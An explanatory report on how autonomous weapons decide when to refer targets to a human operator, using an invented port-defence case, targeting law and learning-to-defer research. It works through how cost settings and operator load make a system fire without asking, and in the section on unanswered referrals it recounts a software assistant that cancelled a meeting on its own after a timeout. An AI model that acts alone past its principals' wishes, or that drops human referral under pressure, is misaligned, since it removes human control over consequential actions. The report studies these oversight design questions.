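# Selective deferral to humans and meaningful human control in military AI

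## How a target is chosen, and where a person can intervene

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Militaries already own many of them. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, includes mines, some loitering munitions (drones that circle an area until they find something to hit), and the automatic guns that shoot down missiles close to a ship. These weapons don't have to use artificial intelligence, though they may. Someone gives the weapon a target profile, which is a general description such as a shape, a speed or a radar signature, and the weapon strikes when its sensors detect a match. The user therefore does not know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when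 or where.

So far, militaries have kept most of these weapons under tight limits. According to the ICRC, they typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians, and almost always with an operator who watches and can step in. Mines are the harmful exception. The limits are loosening as militaries bring AI into targeting and seek weapons that can attack more kinds of targets in more kinds of places.

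One proposal for what people should still do is selective deferral, a design in which the system acts by itself except in situations it flags, which it passes to a person. The flag is the test inside the system that picks out these situations, and each hand-over is a referral. Another proposal is meaningful human control, the demand that people keep enough understanding of the use of force, and enough influence over it, to be answerable for it. States have argued about that phrase since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. Whether a weapon that defers selectively can meet the demand depends a good deal on how an attack unfolds.

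### A port with 10,000 tracks a day

In an invented case, a military unit guards a port in wartime. Its sensors produce 10,000 tracks a day. A track is the running record of one object's position, speed and heading. Most of the objects are birds, civil aircraft and small boats, and a few are hostile drones. The unit's weapon system is allowed to engage targets by itself within a set zone, and it refers the tracks it flags to one operator.

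At ten thousand tracks a day, an operator who had to judge every track would have an average of 8.6 seconds for each, working around the clock, and less when traffic was heavy. Selective deferral is attractive because it reduces this load. If the system flagged one track in a hundred, the operator would get 100 a day, or about one every quarter of an hour.

*Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (lethal autonomous weapon systems), written by Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026) for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes a similar problem. Fast, low-flying drones head for an airbase in formation, and the defenders' command orders an attack on them. People who use the scenario in an exercise can make conditions better or worse, and some variants include difficulties that the port's operator could also face. In one, sensors give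 conflicting readings on whether the drones carry munitions or only cameras, and some tracks may be ghosts, with no object behind them. In another, the drones are detected late and intercepted over a densely populated area.

### From detection to assessment

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual, *JP 3-60* (2018), divides a short-notice attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Military writers call such a sequence a "kill chain". CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, uses the term for the series of actions that ends in an attack.

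In the *find* step at the port, a radar picks up something small and low over the water. Staff class it as a potential target, discard it, or keep looking if they cannot tell. In the *fix* step, they turn more sensors on the object to confirm what it is and exactly where it is, and they estimate how long the chance to hit it will last. Then they *track* it. If they lose it, they usually have to repeat the fix step.

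The decision to attack comes in the fourth step, which the manual calls *target*. Staff check the object against the law and their rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force). They choose a weapon and estimate the damage to anything nearby, and someone with the authority to do so approves the attack. In the *engage* step, the order goes out and the weapon fires. Checks on the object's identity continue throughout, because a change on the scene may affect the decision. The *assess* step is for finding out what the shot did. After a confirmed miss, a commander may authorize another shot.

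A staff can carry out these steps over hours, or a machine can run through them without a break. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes one such machine, the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980. It searches for, detects, evaluates and tracks threats, fires at them and checks the result, with no operator input during the sequence. It therefore performs all of what diplomats and lawyers call a weapon's critical functions: identifying, selecting and engaging a target.

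Selection is hard to define. Sari, a professor of international law, argues that it is a long process of narrowing rather than a single choice. In NATO's planned operations, political leaders first decide which kinds of target the staff may consider. Staff then list candidates, test the intelligence and the legal case for each, move those that pass to a second list, rank them and approve some for attack. Before firing, the crew must still confirm that the object in front of it is the listed target. An autonomous weapon takes over only this last part, matching an object to a profile that people wrote. On this account, even a fully autonomous weapon never does all of the selecting, and the useful question is how the operator and the system divide the work.

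That is correct but incomplete. At the port, people may have chosen only a target profile and a zone on a map. In that case, nobody has looked at the particular object that the weapon is about to hit.

### Four places to intervene

A person can act before the weapon is on, or at one of three points afterwards.

| Where the person acts | At the port | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Prior control: setting limits before activation | The commander sets the zone, the hours and the target profile | The system stays off |
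| Approving each engagement | The operator confirms every shot that the system proposes | No shot |
| Watching with a veto | The operator follows the system's actions and can stop a shot | The system fires |
| Answering a referral | The operator decides only the tracks that the system flags | The default action follows |

The default action is what the designers program the system to do when it refers a decision to the operator and gets no answer. The default can be to hold fire or to shoot, and the choice matters most when the operator is busy.

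People at each point also differ in what they know and how much time they have. The commander who sets limits has time to think and can take measures such as keeping fishing boats out of the zone, but cannot know which objects will turn up. The operator who approves a shot sees a particular object on the screen but may have only seconds to look at it. A person answering referrals sees the cases that the system flagged as doubtful and has no reason to look at the rest. CNA (2018), a US research organization, advised the states negotiating on autonomous weapons that human control works best across the whole targeting process. That advice fits the trade-off, since no single point offers both time and knowledge of the target.

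People can also step in without being asked. In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, Eric Talbot Jensen and Carolyn Sharp argue that states should build command pathways into autonomous weapons so that a person can take over when events go beyond what the system's data can handle. Their example is a Soviet officer who doubted a computer's warning of an incoming missile strike and declined to report it, even though the computer rated its data as highly reliable. There was no strike. Selective deferral instead relies on the system to detect uncertainty, so a system that rates its data as highly reliable may not refer the decision to a person.

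### In, on and off the loop

The process of deciding to use force is usually called "the loop". With a human *in* the loop, the machine cannot engage until a person gives some input. For example, the Patriot air defence system can select targets by itself but will not fire until someone presses a "Confirm" button, according to The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons*. With a human *on* the loop, the machine acts while a person watches and can intervene. A human is *off* the loop (or *out of* it) when, in Nathan Wood's definition, the system selects and engages targets without human input or oversight at the time.

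Selective deferral spans more than one of these categories. The port's operator is in the loop for the flagged tracks. For all the others, the operator is on the loop if anyone is watching and off it if no one is.

In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, would drop the labels altogether. DiNapoli points out that a person's place depends on how widely one draws the loop. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI ethics, includes the same warning. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop is driving the car, and on it if the loop is only keeping speed and distance. Similarly, the port's commander is in a loop that begins with activation and outside one that covers only the shot.

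A worse fault is that the labels set no standard for what the person understands. Someone who presses a "fire" button every time a red light comes on is in the loop, and DiNapoli remarks that someone asleep at the switch is too. The labels also don't specify how much time the person has to decide. The US Army's C-RAM gun shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, but usually has only a brief window before the gun fires hundreds of rounds. A former operator described this as near the limit of what people can react to. Some critics would consider that operator out of the loop, whatever the official description.

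The labels also draw attention to whoever is at the controls and away from the designers. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy's investigation blamed the crew, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. The operator at the port would similarly depend on other people's design choices, including what to flag.

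Officials still talk about humans "in" and "on" the loop. *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (Providence, 2024) complains that Defense Department officials keep telling audiences that policy guarantees a human in the loop, when it never has. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the command that defends North American airspace, used "human on the loop" in the Senate to describe something very like selective deferral. Machines would do what they can and should do, he said, and the system would "identify those key areas where we humans have to be the ones" deciding.

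### The law and the Geneva talks

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. Persi Paoli and colleagues set out the standard wording of the three IHL principles that matter most here.

*Distinction* requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, at all times. They may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.

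*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test concerns what the attacker expects, so someone has to apply it before the attack.

*Precautions in attack* require constant care to spare civilians and every feasible step to avoid, or at least minimize, incidental harm to them. Those who plan or decide on an attack must also do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective.

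Lawyers disagree about when a person has to do this checking if the weapon finds its own targets. The ICRC holds that only people can make these assessments, and that they must make them at activation for every strike that might follow, over the whole area and period of operation. At the port, the commander would have to be satisfied, before switching the system on, that nothing likely to match the profile would be a civilian object. Sari replies that the duty to verify concerns the actual object under attack, so nobody can fully meet it before that object appears. If Sari is right, either the machine or an operator who answers a referral must do part of the checking after activation. On the ICRC's view, a referral may be a useful safeguard, but it cannot make an unlawful activation lawful.

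Sources also disagree about whether these principles can rule out a weapon altogether. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that distinction governs how forces use weapons, so it can limit where and when they deploy autonomous ones but cannot support a blanket ban. The ICRC agrees that much depends on use, but considers some weapons indiscriminate by nature, including any whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain.

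States negotiate on these matters mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty, in force since 1983, restricts or prohibits weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately, and has separate protocols on incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons. In December 2016 its parties decided to set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons (CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties, *Final report*, 2017). Every party is a member, and other states, international organizations, civil society and academics may attend (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Meetings of the Group of Governmental Experts*). The CCW decides by consensus, so one government can hold up all the others. In November 2024, Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers, and the parties had to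 hold their annual meeting in informal mode (Varella, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, 2024).

Under selective deferral, the system decides by default and refers only exceptions to a person. It handles the port's 10,000 tracks and flags some for the operator. The demand for human control, by contrast, starts from the person's responsibility for all 10,000 tracks, including those nobody looked at.

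## Selective deferral: how a system decides to ask a person

For every track at the port, a system that defers selectively has to work out what it would do by itself, and then decide whether to do it or pass the track to the operator. Researchers have studied that second decision since at least 1970, mostly for machines that label images, screen text or help with diagnoses. Almost none of the work in this section is about weapons. The same arithmetic applies to weapons, but the error rates may be different.

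### Selective deferral and its neighbours

In selective deferral, the system itself tests each case to decide whether to ask a person. Other designs that involve a person are easy to confuse with it, but they lack this test.

If a person must approve every engagement, the weapon does not need a test for when to ask, and the operator's workload grows with the number of engagements the weapon proposes.

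When a person supervises a system and can veto its actions, the person decides when to intervene. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a software agent that tries to read a file from the wrong location and fails. A supervisor who notices must choose between taking over, checking the agent's later claims more carefully, and letting it carry on. Under selective deferral, the system makes that choice, and the operator may be looking at something else when the system refers a decision to them.

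A prior limit, such as "Never engage over the ferry lane", does not require the system to ask anyone after activation. "Always ask before engaging over the ferry lane" is a flag, though a crude one because it applies to a whole category of actions. *Safety Sentry* (2026), which deals with software agents, objects to flags of this kind because they interrupt the work whether or not the particular action is dangerous. It proposes sorting each action into execute, ask or refuse. For a weapon, the crude flag has the advantage that a commander can read the rule and know beforehand which decisions the system will refer to a person.

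A lost-link fallback mode determines what a weapon does when it cannot communicate with anyone, such as circling or returning to base. Losing the radio link triggers this mode, regardless of what the target looks like. Unlike selective deferral, it moves decisions from the person to the machine.

Designers can combine approval checkpoints, monitoring and other kinds of oversight. For civilian AI agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends choosing among them based on an action's risk and reversibility.

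### The general rule, applied to one track

The system should refer a track if the expected cost of the person's decision, plus the cost of waiting for it, is less than the expected cost of the best action the machine could take alone. An expected cost is the cost of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added up. In symbols, the system refers when

*C*(person) + *W* < the smaller of *C*(engage) and *C*(hold fire),

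where *W* is the cost of waiting. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of how AI agents handle doubt, gives the same rule with a fee for asking in place of *W*. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) puts it as a purchase: asking an expert pays when the answer should reduce the expected loss by more than the fee.

Suppose the port's system gives a track a 0.97 probability of being hostile. The designers have set a penalty of 1,000 for wrongly engaging a civilian and 50 for letting a hostile drone pass. The units are arbitrary because only the ratios matter.

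If the system engages, it is wrong with probability 0.03, so the expected loss is 0.03 × 1,000 = 30. If it holds fire, the expected loss is 0.97 × 50 = 48.5. Engaging has the lower expected loss, so the system should engage if it cannot ask a person.

The operator is better at this but still errs on 2% of civilian tracks and 5% of hostile ones. The expected loss from the operator's decision is therefore 0.03 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 0.6 for civilians wrongly engaged, plus 0.97 × 0.05 × 50 ≈ 2.4 for drones let through, or about 3 in total.

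| Choice | Quiet day (waiting costs 10) | Raid (waiting costs 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Engage without asking | 30 | 30 |
| Hold fire without asking | 48.5 | 48.5 |
| Refer to the operator | 13 | 43 |
| What the system does | Refers | Fires by itself |

In both columns, the evidence about the track is the same, the chance that it is a civilian is 3 in 100, and the operator's judgment is worth 27 more than the machine's. The system stops asking the operator because the loss from waiting is now greater than 27.

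By the same calculation, on the quiet day the system refers to a person any track that it rates between about 44% and 98.7% likely to be hostile. It holds fire by itself below that range and shoots by itself above it. During the raid, the range narrows to between about 89% and 95.7%. If the penalty for waiting were more than about 44, the system would never refer a track.

### Chow's rule: an errorless person and a fixed fee

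The oldest version of the rule is Chow's reject rule, published in 1970. It follows from the general rule under three simplifying assumptions: the person never errs, so *C*(person) is zero; asking carries a fixed penalty *c*; and every machine error carries a penalty of 1, regardless of type.

If a wrong label has a cost of 1, a machine that picks the most likely label, with probability *p*, has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. It should refer the case to a person when the cost of asking, *c*, is lower than that, that is, when *p* < 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of *c* = 0.2, where the machine decides alone whenever it is more than 80% sure. With two possible labels, the machine never needs to ask if *c* is one half or more, because its best guess is right at least half the time.

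One attraction of Chow's rule is that it does not need exact probabilities. If the penalty for deferring is 0.2, the machine makes the same decision whether its true probability of being correct is 0.88 or 0.96, as long as it estimates that probability to be above 0.8.

At the port, though, a bare confidence threshold would go badly wrong. With a fee of 0.2, the system would shoot at the 0.97 track without asking. It would also treat a track that is 97% likely to be hostile the same as one that is 97% likely to be civilian. Holding fire on the likely civilian has an expected loss of only 0.03 × 50 = 1.5, so there is little reason to ask. Shooting at the likely drone has an expected loss of 30. If the system took these unequal losses into account, with an errorless operator and a fee of 10, it would refer any track with a 20% to 99% probability of being hostile.

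A deferral rule can easily account for some errors being worse than others. Accounting for the person's own errors is harder, because the system then has to estimate how likely the person is to be right in each case.

### Learning to defer

In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced the fixed penalty for deferring with the person's expected loss on the case at hand, and called the result learning to defer. In their example, a model that screens for melanoma does poorly on a rare type without pigment, so a reject rule would send those cases to the doctor. If the doctor does even worse on them, the model should decide despite its low confidence. They also proved that the older approach is a special case of learning to defer, in which the person's loss is the same on every case.

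In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) derived the best rule for deferring when all errors are equally bad. The machine defers if the person's chance of being right on a given case is at least as high as the chance that the machine's own best guess is right. The person may be more likely to be right because they know something the machine cannot. At the port, for example, the operator might reach a boat by radio.

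On the 0.97 track, the machine has a 97% chance of being right. The operator, who is right on 95% of hostile tracks and 98% of civilian ones, has a 95.1% chance. The equal-cost rule compares only accuracy, so it would have the system keep the track and shoot. The cost rule refers the track to the operator on a quiet day, because nearly all the operator's mistakes would be missed drones, at 50 each, and very few would be strikes on civilians, at 1,000 each. Mozannar and Sontag's general formulation allows for unequal costs, but a developer who trained the system on plain accuracy would still get a weapon that fires on tracks it should refer to the operator.

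#### Training the two parts

A deferring system has a classifier, which labels the case, and a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or a person answers. The obvious method is to train the classifier, separately estimate how often the person is right on each kind of case, and defer to the person when they are more likely to be right. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail when the classifier is simple. In their example, the data fall into two groups, and the expert is perfect on the larger one. A classifier that can only draw a straight line, if trained on all the data, may fail to separate the labels in either group. The system would do better if it left the larger group to the expert and the classifier learned the smaller one well.

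They therefore train both parts together. The model has one output for each label and an extra output for "defer". Training raises the score of the true label on every example, and raises the score of "defer" only on examples the person got right. In use, the system chooses the output with the highest score. They prove that this training objective is consistent, which means that its ideal solution is also the best possible rule for deferring.

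Madras and colleagues had proposed two other methods. One fits two thresholds to a finished model's score, and the system passes every case scoring between them to a person. The other trains neural networks to produce both the prediction and the decision to defer.

#### The data this needs

Each training example needs a case, the correct answer, and a person's decision. For the port, these are a recorded track, what the object turned out to be, and the operator's call. Such data are scarce even in civilian life. Madras and colleagues found real decisions hard to obtain and evaluate, so they used partly synthetic data. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most methods still learn their deferral rule in advance from labelled cases and observed expert decisions. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) suggests that developers can train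 good rules with far fewer queries to experts, which would reduce the cost of collecting operators' answers.

It does not help establish what each track actually was, and a track that turns away and disappears may never get a label. The most important examples, civilians who look like attackers, are also likely to be the rarest. Exercises can supply more of them, but operators may decide differently when they know that nobody will die.

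### A limited supply of attention

One operator cannot take every track on which a person would do better. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, worked out how the rule changes under a referral budget, which is the maximum share of cases that can go to a person, say 1%, or 100 tracks a day at the port. The best policy refers the tracks on which the machine's expected loss exceeds the person's by the most, until the budget runs out. This means the system refers a track only if the difference in expected loss exceeds some threshold *t*. If the budget is large enough to cover every track on which the person would do better, *t* is zero.

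For the 0.97 track the difference is 27. If a hundred other tracks that day have differences above 35, the system will not refer it, even though the operator would have judged it much better than the machine. So *t* sets the minimum difference for referral, as the penalty for waiting does, but the size of the staff determines *t*, and hiring a second operator would lower it.

Okati and colleagues also proved that the best model for full automation can no longer be the best once people decide some of the cases. A developer who adds referrals to a finished weapon may therefore lose some of the benefit of referring cases to people.

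#### Queues

A daily budget sets an average, but raids arrive unevenly. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models a system in which a language model answers questions or refers them to experts who work through a queue. Its rule is close to Chow's, but the penalty for a referral changes. The penalty includes the expert's time and the extra delay that the referral causes, now and later. When the queue is full, the system cannot refer questions.

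Their formula for clearing a queue can produce both waiting costs at the port. Suppose the operator clears one track per round, each waiting track costs 10 per round, and no new tracks arrive. Adding a track to an empty queue then costs 10, while adding one behind three others costs 40, so three waiting tracks are enough to change the quiet-day answer to the raid answer.

They assume that the experts are always right, which makes referral look better than it is. They also point out that the system learns whether its answer was correct only when it refers the question. If it becomes too confident about some kind of case early on, it stops referring those cases and never gets the feedback that would correct it. To avoid this, their algorithm uses a deliberately low estimate of its own accuracy, so it refers more questions at the beginning.

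#### People who tire

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that a person's accuracy stays constant, and instead assumes that each referral tires the person and makes the next answer worse. In one test, on images from 100 categories, the machine was right about 65% of the time. The simulated people started at between 70% and 90%, improved briefly as they warmed up, then fell towards 40% to 50%, so a referral late in a session could make the result worse. The method sets both a lower and an upper limit on the person's workload, and it was more accurate than the alternatives at every split of work between person and machine tested.

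*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) keeps the rule that compares the system's and the person's chances of being right, but lets the person's chance vary over time. The system estimates that chance from the person's recent record. In use, the record covers only the cases the system referred, so a person who has had no referrals for an hour is judged on old evidence. The method beat rules that ignore time. The experts were again simulated, although some simulations followed the accuracy of real annotators. Neither project shows how an air defence operator would perform over time.

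### Choices that unfold over time

This section has so far treated each track as a single decision, but a real track lasts for seconds or minutes. At each update, the system can shoot, hold fire, ask, or keep watching. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* treats this as an optimal stopping problem. Waiting may bring evidence about whether help is needed, but the system risks waiting until help is no longer useful. It therefore has to flag the right cases and flag them early enough for a person to help.

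In *ReDAct* (2026), an agent run by a small model works through a sequence of actions and hands individual ones to a larger model when its uncertainty is high. High uncertainty or risk is a common trigger, but *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to doubt it. Two situations can be equally likely to end in failure, even though a handover would save one and come too late for the other. A better trigger is how much a handover would improve the outcome. Among situations with a high failure score in one simulated environment, handing over was the best choice in 46% of cases and giving up was best in 48%, and the score could not be used to distinguish them. Making the score a more accurate probability did not help, because the cases stayed in the same order.

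They then ran the two triggers on 300 new tasks. The system that estimated the value of handing over did so less often than the one that went by the risk of failure (35% of tasks versus 48%) and succeeded more often (45% versus 37%). The help came from a stronger AI model, so the result is little evidence about handing over to people, but the same reasoning applies to the port. A drone two minutes away and a drone four seconds away may be equally hard to identify, but only the first is worth an operator's attention, because it leaves time to help.

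Nobody yet has a generally reliable method for deciding when a system should ask a person. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tested 23 ways of learning when to yield control and when to take it back, in 19 simulated environments. The systems had no contact with the expert during training and then faced unfamiliar tasks. No method was consistently best, and all of them fell well short of the best achievable performance. A weapon that met a new enemy tactic would face a similarly unfamiliar task.

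#### When no answer comes

A system that asks a person for a decision also needs a rule for what to do if nobody answers. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, learned this from software assistants that managed their colleagues' meetings. The first version asked the user and waited indefinitely for an answer, while other people sat in the meeting room. The developers then added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant acted by itself. One assistant then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because nobody had answered in time.

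They had the system plan a whole sequence in advance. It would ask a person, wait for a set time, perhaps accept some disadvantage to postpone the deadline, and only then act. The value of a plan depends on how good each party's decision is likely to be, how likely an answer is by each moment, and how much harm the delay does.

The default action then affects whether the system should ask. For the 0.97 track on a quiet day, if the default is to hold fire, an unanswered referral means a loss of 48.5 plus the loss from waiting. Referring is then worthwhile only if the operator answers at least 63% of the time. If the default is to shoot, 37% is enough. Defaulting to hold fire, which looks more cautious, therefore makes the system more likely to shoot without asking, because an unanswered referral leads to a greater loss.

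### Who sets the costs

Whether the system refers the 0.97 track depends little on the operator's skill. If the operator erred on 10% of civilian tracks instead of 2%, the expected loss from the operator's decision would rise from about 3 to about 5.4, but the system would still refer the track on the quiet day and shoot during the raid.

The penalties matter far more. If the designers had set the penalty for wrongly engaging a civilian at 2,000, the system would refer this track to a person even in the raid. At 400, it would shoot without asking even on a quiet day. The ratio of 1,000 to 50 also means that killing a civilian counts the same as letting 20 drones through. If the system had nobody to ask, that ratio would make it shoot at anything it rated more than 95.2% likely to be hostile. Someone has to choose the ratio, since no sensor measures it, and the penalty for waiting depends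 partly on how many operators someone chooses to put on shift.

An 80% confidence threshold implies that every kind of error is equally bad and that asking a person is one-fifth as bad as an error. This is true even if the software doesn't state these values and the engineer who set the threshold didn't consider them.

Scerri and colleagues let users set safety constraints that stop an assistant from taking certain actions, whatever the result of its calculation. At the port, a commander could forbid the system to engage without an operator's answer whenever the chance that a track is civilian is above 1%. The system would then have to refer the 0.97 track to the operator or leave it unengaged, even in a raid, and more drones would get through. Whoever writes that constraint, or sets the values used in the calculation when there is no constraint, decides, before any track appears, when the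 system will ask a person.

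## Critical states: what can be flagged and what is missed

The rule for referring a track to the operator uses only the probabilities and penalties that the system already has. A critical state is a situation in which a person ought to decide, and the reason may not appear in those numbers at all. There are four common criteria for a critical state:

- The system is uncertain.
- The stakes are high.
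- The situation is unlike the system's training data.
- The law or morality calls for judgment.

Doubt, high stakes, unfamiliarity and the need for legal or moral judgment do not always occur together. An airliner on its usual route past a port is a high-stakes track because shooting it down would be a catastrophe, but its identity is not in doubt. A drifting weather balloon may be unlike anything in the training data and still be unimportant. Engineers have ways to measure doubt, stakes and unfamiliarity, though all of them can fail when conditions change. They have only begun trying to measure the need for legal or moral judgment.

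### Doubt

A system's confidence is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it turns out to be right. About 97 in 100 of the tracks that the port's system rates 97% likely to be hostile should be hostile. Checking this requires collecting many such tracks and finding out what each one was. If only 80 in 100 were hostile, the expected loss from engaging would be 200, not the 30 that the system uses.

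Conformal prediction turns confidence scores into a flag with a known error rate. At the port, engineers would take perhaps 1,000 past tracks that they had kept out of training and have since identified. They score each track as 1 minus the probability the system gave to the correct label, so a high score means a bad mistake. They then find the score that 99% of these tracks do not exceed (in practice slightly more than 99%, to allow for the limited sample). If that score is 0.9, the system lists, for each new track, every label to which it gives a probability of at least 0.1. When the system gives a track a 97% probability of being hostile, it lists only "hostile" and acts by itself. At 85%, it also lists "civilian", and the track goes to the operator.

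The list will include the correct label at least 99% of the time, on average, as long as the old and new tracks are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference.

Even then, a low average error rate can hide serious failures. At 10,000 tracks a day, a one percent error rate means 100 errors a day. If 100 tracks a day are critical, the system could be confidently wrong about every one of them and still meet the guarantee.

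The guarantee also stops holding when conditions change. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models that predict chronic kidney disease, with a target of including the correct answer 90% of the time. Four met the target on test patients from the original data. On a second group of patients, all five included the correct answer less than 25% of the time.

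*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven engineering problems, such as predicting the strength of concrete older than any in the training data. Each method gives a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. In familiar conditions, the conformal methods' ranges contained it at least 94.6% of the time on every problem. Under the most severe changes, the 11 methods that always give an answer averaged between 40% and 75%. The other method, which can decline to answer, stayed near 95% on the cases it answered but declined 85% of all cases. At the port, that would mean 8,500 referrals a day.

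Declining does not help if the inputs look normal but their meaning has changed. In one of the seven problems, nearly all of an air-quality sensor's readings stayed within the usual range as autumn turned to winter, but the same reading now corresponded to a different level of pollution. Something similar could happen at the port if families began to flee at night in fast boats. The system would have been trained on many tracks with that speed and heading, nearly all of them from attackers, so it would mistake the families for attackers with high confidence.

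Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, recovered some of the lost reliability by adjusting the threshold for new conditions. The adjustment also lengthened the lists of possible labels, which for a weapon would mean more referrals. They tested it on handwritten digits and small photographs.

### Stakes

An early measure of stakes comes from Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*. Their example is a self-driving car. On an empty highway, it hardly matters whether the car speeds up a little or drifts slightly to the left. If the vehicle in front brakes hard, only one action will do. They therefore call a situation *s* critical when

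(the highest *Q*(*s*, *a*) of any action) − (the average *Q*(*s*, *a*) over all actions) > *t*.

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the system's estimate of the total reward it will receive if it takes action *a* and then acts as well as it can, and *t* is a threshold the designers choose.

With the port's penalties of 1,000 and 50, the gap is the average expected loss of the two actions minus the smaller one.

| Chance that the track is hostile | Loss if it engages | Loss if it holds fire | Gap |
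|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 990 | 0.5 | 495 |
| 50% | 500 | 25 | 238 |
| 95.2% | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| 97% | 30 | 48.5 | 9 |
| 100% | 0 | 50 | 25 |

The gap in expected loss between firing and holding fire is largest for an obvious civilian aircraft, where holding fire is plainly right and the system doesn't need the operator's help. It is zero when the two actions are equally bad, which is when the operator's knowledge could help most. The gap measures how much the choice matters, so a flag based on it alone would refer every airliner to the operator. The expected loss of the system's best action is a better guide to when it needs help. This loss is 0.5 for the obvious civilian and 48 when the two actions are equally bad.

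Huang and colleagues designed the measure to help people decide whether to trust a system and when to take over, by showing them which situations it treats as critical, rather than for referrals. In one study, 72 people judged systems that play the video game Pong. Some saw a set of critical states that included a wrong action, and their trust fell sharply. Others saw a set that lacked an important state, and they trusted the system about as much as people who saw the complete set. They took control somewhat more often, but the evidence for that was weak. A commander who reviews examples of what a weapon flags may likewise not notice that an important situation is missing.

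The measure can miss critical states because *Q* is the system's own estimate. A car that has not learned why red lights matter will compute a small gap at a red light, so it will not flag that state. A fixed rule, such as "refer any engagement within 500 metres of a hospital", does not use learned values but needs a correct map.

### Unfamiliar inputs

The usual detectors of unfamiliar inputs may be a weak safeguard when conditions change. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these detectors do not measure unfamiliarity. Some measure how far an input lies from the training examples, using features the model has learned. Others check whether the model is unsure which of its labels to apply. An input of an entirely new kind can pass both tests.

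In one demonstration, a model trained to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart was shown dogs. It had never needed to learn what separates a dog from a cat, so it placed the dogs among the cats. Given one image of a dog and one from a familiar category, a distance-based detector would rate the dog as more unusual only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

They also tested detectors based on uncertainty with 14 image models. When they set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, on average more than 60% of unfamiliar ones also passed. Detection improved only slowly as models got bigger. On a hard test, any detector using the features of even the largest model, which had learned from internet-scale data, would still have an error of over 5%. Adding an "anything else" label worked only if the training examples for that label resembled the new inputs.

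The detectors do better on easier tests. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that several of them separate familiar from unfamiliar images well on a standard set of small photographs, but their scores for different kinds of unfamiliar image overlap heavily. An operator at the port might learn from a detector's flag that a track is odd, but not whether a faulty sensor or a new type of boat caused it.

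Training a model to flag unusual inputs can also make it worse at coping with changes it should handle. Li and colleagues found that training a model to be unsure about unusual images reduced its accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar ones. A targeting system trained to be wary of anything unusual may, for example, become worse at recognizing a fishing boat in the rain.

There is little public evidence on weapons. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) warns that a weapon whose developers have validated it only in temperate Europe may perform worse in the tropics, even if its training data included tropical scenes. Repeated tuning for the European tests could be enough to cause this. The paper adds that such failures can be hard to detect because people can't fully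 inspect how the models reach their outputs. Its argument is based on the general record of AI systems and on hypothetical cases, not weapon trials, but it is consistent with the results from medicine and engineering.

### Situations that call for judgment

No sensor measures whether a person should make a particular decision, but DARPA, the US military's research agency, has tried to quantify the ethical difficulty of military situations. Its call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), described a two-phase program lasting 24 months. DARPA asked for benchmarks that score how ethically difficult a scenario is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to handle it. Possible inputs included no-strike lists, the distance to people and property, and estimates of collateral damage.

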